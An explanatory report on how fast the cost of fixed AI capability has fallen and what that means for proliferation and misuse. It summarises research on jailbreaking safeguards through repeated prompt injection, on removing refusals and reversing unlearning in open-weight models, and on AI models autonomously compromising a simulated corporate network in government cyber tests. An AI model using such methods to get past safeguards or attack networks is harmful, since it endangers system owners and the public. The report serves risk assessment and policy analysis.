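# The falling cost of AI capability and its effect on proliferation and misuse

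## Why a given AI capability gets cheaper, and who gains (2023 to 2025)

In recent years, the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI performance has fallen severalfold each year. Capabilities that only a few well-funded companies can afford at first become affordable for smaller firms and universities, and later for individuals. This matters commercially, but also for safety, because lower costs also give access to people who would misuse these capabilities.

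The AI model behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the model, the developer feeds it text, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Providers measure it in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word, and usually quote a price per million tokens.

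Any claim that AI has become cheaper needs a fixed standard of performance. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers, so here a capability level means a given score on a given benchmark. The cost of reaching that level has two parts. The developer pays once for training, often millions of dollars, before anyone can use the model. Inference, which means running the model, costs a little each time, so the bill grows with use. Someone who wants a model free of another company's controls has to pay for training, unless a developer has released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. With an open-weight model, the user pays only for inference.

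### The cost of training

Training a model to classify images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Heim and Pilz in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

Better hardware explains part of the fall in cost. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. The rest comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. This progress was faster than the hardware gains. For ImageNet, the operations required halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Language models have followed a similar path. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an illustration in which, at a threefold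 improvement a year, a training run that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

Threefold comes from work that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. A newer estimate, of which Ho is again the first author, is sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

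C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of four models of different sizes trained with one recipe. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, which implies that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The weak point is k, because it rests on so few models. Across the three families, the estimate ranges from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

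Other methods give higher numbers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run to reach each capability level. The 60× in its title is a weighted average, and the median is 16×. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, reviews the whole literature and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two- to fiftyfold. Three- to sixfold is therefore a cautious estimate, and the exact rate is still unknown.

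Some of this progress comes from better training data and distillation rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Developers have learned to filter their training text and to generate some of it artificially. In distillation, a smaller or later model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation saves latecomers compute, but someone must first train the stronger model, and distillation alone does not let latecomers surpass it.

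### The cost of use

Cheaper chips also lower the cost of inference, by about 1.3-fold a year according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Most of the remaining savings come from doing less arithmetic per token, which depends largely on the number of parameters in use.

Developers can get the same performance from fewer parameters through distillation or by training a small model for longer. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens of training text per parameter gives the best result for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on far more text than this, which costs more up front but makes every later answer cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold. The price per token can therefore fall while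 training costs rise, so a lower price is poor evidence that the model has become cheaper to make.

Engineers have also made models of a given size cheaper to serve. They store intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the chips don't have to recompute them. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts the next tokens and the large one corrects any errors. A mixture-of-experts design activates only part of the network for each token. Competition between providers lowers prices further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes a gain of about threefold a year to algorithms, after removing the effects of hardware and, as far as possible, competition; the total fall in price is larger.

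### What DeepSeek-V3's figures show

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported training DeepSeek-V3, which came close to leading American models on some tasks, in 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the best-known number in this debate. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100.

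The reported training hours are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard scaling formulas to the model's size and 14.8 trillion training tokens and estimates about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 million hours. Later models fall in a similar range. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and about 1.4 million for the much smaller Olmo 3.1.

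But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek itself stated, and because it is based on a rental rate, it does not show the cost of owning a cluster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, and put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. He judged DeepSeek-V3 comparable to American models seven to ten months older. He argued that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so a somewhat weaker model at an eighth of the price was to be expected. Amodei had a commercial interest in making this argument, but his arithmetic is consistent with the independent estimates above.

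The figure also leaves out the cost of developing the team's skill, so it is best read as the price of one more run for a team that already knows how to do it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had done comparable engineering well. A newcomer with $6 million could not have bought the same result.

### The access effect and the performance effect

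If everyone's costs fall together, it is not obvious who gains. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), a working paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, addresses this question with a formal model adapted from one that Tucker and colleagues built in 2020 for gains in data efficiency. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, where f_h is the price performance of hardware. Those operations yield a performance of f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. The combined function, called compute efficiency, turns dollars into performance and improves whenever either part does.

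An improvement means that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also lets every investor, including the largest, get more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose that training a model to some capability level X costs $400 million today, and that this cost falls fourfold a year, roughly the combined effect of threefold annual algorithmic progress and cheaper chips. Suppose also that a laboratory has a fixed budget of $100 million for a model, a company $7 million and a university group $100,000.

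| Year | Cost of reaching X | Who can afford it | The laboratory's budget as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | Nobody | 0.25 |
| 1 | $100 million | Laboratory | 1 |
| 3 | $6.25 million | Laboratory and company | 16 |
| 6 | About $98,000 | All three | 1,024 |

The university group gets X five years after the laboratory. By then the laboratory can train a model with about a thousand times the effective compute that X requires, so its lead over the group in compute is the same as it was at the start. The delay shrinks to just under four years if the yearly decline is sixfold, and to three years if it is tenfold.

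Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will tend to discover new dangerous capabilities first, because such capabilities probably require high performance, which the biggest spenders reach earliest. They allow for exceptions among specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 needed, and similar biological tools could be dangerous without a large budget. Even the first developer to train a dangerous model may not learn of the hazard until after release if it doesn't test carefully.

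The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret, which widens the gap. If a model's weights are published or stolen, the gap closes immediately for that model. Distillation also mainly spreads access, since it copies a level of capability that another developer has already reached.

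### Why spending rises as costs fall

The performance effect helps explain why cheaper training has not led to smaller budgets. After DeepSeek's release, Epoch AI argued in an essay that demand for chips would rise, while many commentators expected it to fall. It reasoned that better methods make large training runs more worthwhile and that cheaper AI has more uses, especially where it can replace human labour. Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress.

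Supporters of this view often invoke the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption. The essay rightly treats the analogy with caution, since most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers consumption on balance. Computing's share of the American economy grew to about 1% by 2000, then fell as the market became saturated. There is no sign yet of a similar decline for AI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

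### The case for convergence

Three researchers at MIT doubt that this money will buy a lasting lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from the scaling law for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is now training compute, and the loss cannot fall below 1.7 with any amount of compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each successive increase reduces the loss by less.

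The paper compares a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model with a leader who starts at the same amount but increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the same progress in hardware (1.4-fold a year) and algorithms (2.8-fold). The leader's loss falls faster at first, but later both developers approach the minimum loss and the gap closes. With these values, the formula gives a starting loss of about 2.55 and a gap that peaks at about 0.2 a little over three years in. Ten years after the peak, the gap is below 0.05. The timing depends heavily on the exponent, and using an older scaling law delays the peak to about year ten.

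The gap to the best models closes faster for people who only want to use a model. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget runs a model ten times larger, which corresponds to a hundred times the training compute. The paper's evidence fits this half of the argument better. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best available. A comparison of models by size was inconclusive and, if anything, showed a constant or widening gap.

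Both sides accept the access effect but disagree about whether extra performance at the top keeps producing capabilities that matter. Pilz and colleagues assume no ceiling, though they acknowledge that steeply diminishing returns would act like one and let others catch up. Gundlach and colleagues think returns do diminish in this way, at least for models trained to predict a fixed body of human text. They say they are unsure about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and about contests where a slight edge wins. This uncertainty is a serious limitation because every model that Ho and colleagues found advancing the frontier after September 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that relies on reinforcement learning, and frontier capability on their scale showed no sign of levelling off.

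Both models assume that algorithmic progress is equally useful at every budget, which Gundlach's own later work calls into question. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), of which he is the first author, attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow: the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, someone training on $1,000 gets much less from new methods than the Meek Models calculation assumes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the point as settled. Epoch AI does not, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusion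 concerns runs 100,000 times larger. Even if the conclusion is right, it mainly limits those who train from scratch, since a small actor can still pick up the results of large runs by distillation or by downloading weights.

The dispute matters less for some kinds of misuse. A lead in capability is valuable where the better model can counter the worse one, as when a defender finds and repairs software flaws before an attacker with a weaker model can exploit them. This may not hold in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where harm depends on an absolute level of capability, the important date in the example above is the year the university group can afford X, which the laboratory's thousandfold advantage does not postpone. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the trend's end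 point, at which a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

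## How fast the price has fallen (2025 to 2026)

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper to use range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Nearly all of them track the price at fixed capability, meaning the price of using the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods, and because some measure the price per token while others measure the price of completing a test.

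### The price of a token

In March 2025, researchers at Epoch AI published the estimate with the widest range. They used the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as capability levels. For each level, they listed the cheapest model that reached it at each date, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), two sets of competition mathematics problems, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

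The price fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50-fold. On data from after January 2024 alone, the median was 200-fold. The series for GPT-4's MMLU score of 86% ran as follows:

| Date | Cheapest model at that level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
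| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

That is a 208-fold fall in 23 months, and the fitted line gives a rate of about 16-fold a year. The 900-fold figure is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on only four models. Reaching that score cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December, when Microsoft released Phi-4. The 900-fold rate extends the line fitted to those seven months to a full year. Every rate above 200-fold is based on less than a year of data, which is too little to show whether the pace would last.

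All the trends together rest on 36 price observations, many of which appear in several series. The data also contain no reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and so use many more tokens. Contamination is also a problem, because a small model trained on leaked test questions scores above its real ability and seems to match a better model at a fraction of the price. Denain acknowledged these weaknesses a year later in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) and estimated that prices fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

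### The price of a finished test

Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT dealt with the token problem in *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They counted the tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, reasoning included, and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. Their benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software. They dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to the rest:

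log P = β₀ + β₁ logit(S) + β₂ t

P is the price of running the benchmark, S is the score, and t is the date. The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further points are hard to gain or lose. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price with the score held constant.

Gundlach and his colleagues found that the price fell five- to tenfold a year. The evidence is strongest for GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models, and weakest for SWE-bench Verified, with 21 prices for 19 models. They give three reasons for finding a slower fall than Epoch AI did: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, their data began after the first burst of price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

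The rate of decline varied widely around the average. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The paper suggests that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may help more at high scores. But models reached low scores long ago, so the easy savings there may already have been made.

A model that often fails can be expensive even if each attempt is cheap. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) therefore measures the expected spending per correct answer. This cost fell 24.5-fold per year for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold for the harder AIME 2024. The study also tested common ways of making an existing model more accurate, such as taking a majority vote over many answers. These rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost, and most of the savings came from better models.

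### Hardware, algorithms and competition

A seller's price can fall without its costs falling, because it can also cut its profit margin. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* proposes treating the lowest price on offer as a fair guide to cost where many companies sell the same thing, since they undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of supplying it. Open-weight models come closest to this kind of market because any company can host them.

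*The Price of Progress* uses the same logic to separate the causes. Prices fell somewhat faster for closed models than for open-weight ones, which the paper attributes to shrinking margins. In the middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, for example, the price dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance. Dividing the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices gives the algorithmic gain of about threefold a year mentioned earlier.

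Hardware contributes less. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year over nine years. The threefold algorithmic gain is more lasting than price cuts that come from lower margins, because companies can raise their margins again. This matters for misuse because everyone who knows a better method can keep using it.

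### Rising costs at the frontier

Frontier models keep getting more expensive to run, even as the price of any fixed level of capability falls. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on its benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In one extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed.

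The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this burden will persist. He says reinforcement learning improves a model mainly by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs each time they want the improvement. He compared two curves that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised its score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

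Denain, in his reply for Epoch AI, agrees that new abilities often cost a lot per use at first. He doubts that the cost stays high, and notes that Ord's cost comparison covered only models that were the best available at release. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and the price then falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later. Denain also finds the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI's charts show few data points and omit the amounts of compute.

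Denain has the better evidence on persistence, but Ord's point still matters for who gets a new capability first. If the starting price keeps rising, the richest users will have each new capability to themselves for longer, even if its price then falls steeply. Denain also expects limits to how far the price can fall. Below some size, a model may be unable to do long, varied tasks however well its developer distils it, and heavily distilled models already seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

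### Thirteenfold a year

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with better data. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, they looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit. Since 2023 the cost had fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

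Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance fell seven- to tenfold a year in games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a capability until competitors catch up. This pattern would also explain some of the spread between high and low score bands in *The Price of Progress*.

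Their main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. This cost $0.30 per question with a model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. They call the first model o3, but 31 January was the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model that came out before the full o3. The price in this example fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than their average.

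The fall was also uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch AI's costs for FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. TechSpot also urges caution about the comparison in Roodman and Bye's title, in which AI prices fall four times as fast as DNA sequencing prices and 18 times as fast as lithium battery prices. The detailed AI data start only in 2023, while the computing series ends in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973.

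### Why an index of the whole market falls more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, November 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. It estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano came out. The quality-adjusted price did not fall from January to July 2026.

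Zhu set out to build the kind of price index that a statistical agency might use, and such an index has to cover every model on sale. He fits an equation of this form:

log p = α + βθ + δₜ

Here p is a model's price per token, θ is its capability, and β is the premium buyers pay for more capability. The term δₜ shifts prices at every capability level up or down each month, and the index tracks that shift.

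An invented market with four models shows how far this can depart from the price at fixed capability.

| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| C | 2 | Not yet on sale | $1 |
| D | 3 | Not yet on sale | $10 |

A buyer who needs capability 2 paid $10 in January and pays $1 in December, a tenfold fall. An index that follows each model's own price shows no change, because neither A nor B became cheaper. Zhu's equation, fitted to these six prices, gives a fall of one half. The estimate reflects the better value of C and D, but it also includes B, which still sells for $10 even though buyers no longer need it.

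This accounts for only part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price per token fell only 37% a year for models above the January 2025 median and 57% for those in the top quarter. Differences in token use explain some of the rest, because a newer model may need far fewer tokens for the same result, as in Denain's FrontierMath example. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish a fall. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they cannot confirm or refute the 13-fold estimate.

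The capability scale adds further uncertainty. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check for contamination showed signs of it. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the estimated fall to about 30% a year, because it changed the distances between models on the scale. A check on 56 models with usage records for 2025 found a much faster fall, about sevenfold, or about 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the most used models. Buyers seem to have moved to the models that offered the most for the money.

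Official statistics need an index of the whole market, but for misuse the price of the cheapest sufficient model matters more, because a person planning an attack needs only one model. That price can fall sharply while the market index stays flat. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, calculates that the cost of reaching one level on a composite capability index fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August. Zhu's index did not move for most of that period. The company needed a model to read about ten thousand scientific papers, which would have cost several thousand dollars in March and cost a little over a hundred in August.

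List prices also don't reflect a provider's power to refuse a customer. But *The Price of Progress* found that in November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the low- and mid-priced range of models with the best GPQA Diamond scores for their price, while closed models led mainly at the highest scores. So for many capability levels, the cheapest model that was good enough was one its developer could no longer control.

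### When a task becomes affordable

These rates make it possible to estimate when a task will come within a given budget. Suppose the task costs P today and its price falls g-fold a year. After t years it costs P/gᵗ, and setting this equal to the budget B gives

t = ln(P/B) / ln(g)

For a task that costs $100,000 and a person who can spend $1,000, the wait depends heavily on which rate applies.

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Years from $100,000 to $1,000 |
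|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman, average | 1.8 |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, lower end | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress*, algorithms alone | 4.2 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, whole market per token | 9.0 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to misuse, for the reasons above. The third is a cautious case in which chips stop getting cheaper and margins stop shrinking. A constant rate is a simplification, because prices fall fastest when a capability is new. If the yearly rate of decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the price of a task that a model has only just managed falls to $1,000 in about 1.4 years. For a task at a capability level that is already two years old, the price takes about three years to fall that far at 4.7-fold a year.

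In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) assume that the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, because chips improve 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold (4.5-fold combined, rounded down). At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that cheaper AI may not be enough where people compete directly, as in cyber-defence, because both attackers and defenders would use more of it.

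All of these dates assume that the particular task follows the average trend across benchmarks, which it may not. Someone who applied the 13-fold rate to FrontierMath in 2025 could have waited more than a year, with costs nearly flat, before the sudden drop. The threefold fall that Denain reports for the same year at a score of 27% suggests that the timing can differ even between score levels on one benchmark. Work outside a benchmark also requires things that the price per question leaves out, such as a person's time to check the results. If no model can do the task yet, the formula has no starting price.

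## What cheaper capability has meant for proliferation and misuse (2025 to 2026)

Cheaper AI increases harm only where cost was holding people back. The evidence on this is thinner than the evidence on prices, and it differs greatly between fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### The International AI Safety Report

The broadest official review is the International AI Safety Report, which governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The first edition, from January 2025, treated the open release of model weights as affecting many kinds of risk. An update in October 2025 covered advances in capability and emerging risks in biology and cyber-offence. A month later, in *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than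 a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was narrowing. They judged the techniques for preventing misuse of open-weight models to be immature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second full edition, says that AI systems have become "substantially more capable, affordable, and widely adopted" since the first. It links lower costs to proliferation most directly in its discussion of distillation and methods that spread training across many separate computers. These techniques reduce the need for large central facilities, so actors with fewer resources can increasingly develop and run powerful systems.

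They are more cautious about harm. They conclude that free or cheap tools have made it much easier to produce harmful fake images, voices and video at scale, but they have no reliable figures for the resulting fraud or abuse. They find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, but leave open whether this has made attacks more frequent or more severe, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. They are unsure how far material obstacles still stop people who get help from AI from developing biological weapons.

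Models became better and cheaper over the same period, so even a well-measured rise in misuse would be hard to attribute to lower prices rather than greater capability.

### From a lower price to harm

A lower price can lead to harm in three ways, each of which also depends on other conditions. More people can afford a capability, each of them can make more attempts, or models can become small enough to run on hardware that no provider monitors.

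Affordability matters most where money or skill was the main obstacle. Voice and image fakery now comes close to this, because many of the tools cost little or nothing, need no technical knowledge and allow anonymous use. In cybercrime, underground markets sell ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware to people who could not have built them. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures, and cheaper tokens provide none of these. Many specialised biology tools are already free, so a further fall in price would hardly change who can get them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

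The value of extra attempts follows from simple probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack works once in a hundred tries and each try costs $100 in AI use. A budget of $1,000 buys ten tries and a 10% chance of success. If the price falls tenfold, the same budget buys a hundred tries and a 63% chance. This assumes that a failed try doesn't alert anyone, that the model doesn't fail for the same reason every time, and that AI use is the main cost. The last assumption often doesn't hold for propaganda, because reaching an audience tends to cost more than producing the material. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own services found little sign that people shared the output widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated.

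Repeated attempts can defeat an AI model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who use prompt injection, meaning inputs designed to get round those safeguards, succeed about half the time if they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A provider that notices the early failures can suspend the account before an attempt succeeds.

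That protection disappears when people run a model on their own hardware. They can retry as often as they like, and nobody else sees the requests. Causing harm this way requires an open-weight model good enough for the task, a machine that can run it, and a way to remove the model's refusals. The refusals are easy to remove. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to be harder to reverse.

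Sexual images of children are the clearest case of harm from models outside a provider's control. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common AI tools for making them. The use of such models in cybercrime is less developed. Security researchers have found experimental malware that requests new code from an AI service while it runs, to evade antivirus software. The provider can disable this malware by suspending the attacker's account. Putting a model inside the malware would prevent this, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current models were too large. The model size needed for a given capability keeps shrinking, so capable models may become small enough.

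### How far open-weight models lag

How soon people can use a dangerous capability without being monitored depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and recent estimates range from three months to a year. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming card could run open-weight models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated the gap for cybersecurity alone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated a gap of only about three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

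The estimates differ partly because they include models of different sizes. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate covers only models that fit in a gaming card's limited memory, which excludes the largest open-weight models. Raschka's includes any model that people can download, even if it needs a server full of expensive chips. Someone who rents such a server has to deal with a hosting company, which may keep records or ask questions.

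The estimates also cover different abilities. Raschka used general benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, and a model can do well on those while remaining weaker at hacking. The estimates also depend on when they were made, because the gap shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows with the next closed release. Since Raschka compared only publicly released models, the gap to the strongest models inside the leading companies is probably longer than three months.

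For cyberattacks, the six to seven months is the most useful figure. After an ability first appears in a closed model, defenders have roughly that long before it reaches one that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Someone who needs to work in complete privacy on one cheap machine may have to wait longer.

### A network attack for $168

AI systems can now reliably carry out long attacks with many stages, which Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they could not do. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest of them.

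Zero Energy simulates a corporate network with stronger security controls. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute reviewed the network's security design and did not deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

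The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, suggests that detection could matter a good deal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate on evasion was 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

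The $168 is the cost of a new capability. It is not evidence of a trend, because GPT-5.6 Sol could not produce the same result at any price AISI tried. It does show that a capability can be cheap from the start, an exception to Ord's concern that only the richest users will be able to afford new abilities at first.

At this level, further price cuts would increase the number of attacks each person could pay for but hardly change the number of people who could pay for one. At the median cost, $10,000 buys about 60 runs. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the average rate Emberson and Roodman found, the same amount would buy more than 770. Attacks on real networks would probably take more tries than the simulation did.

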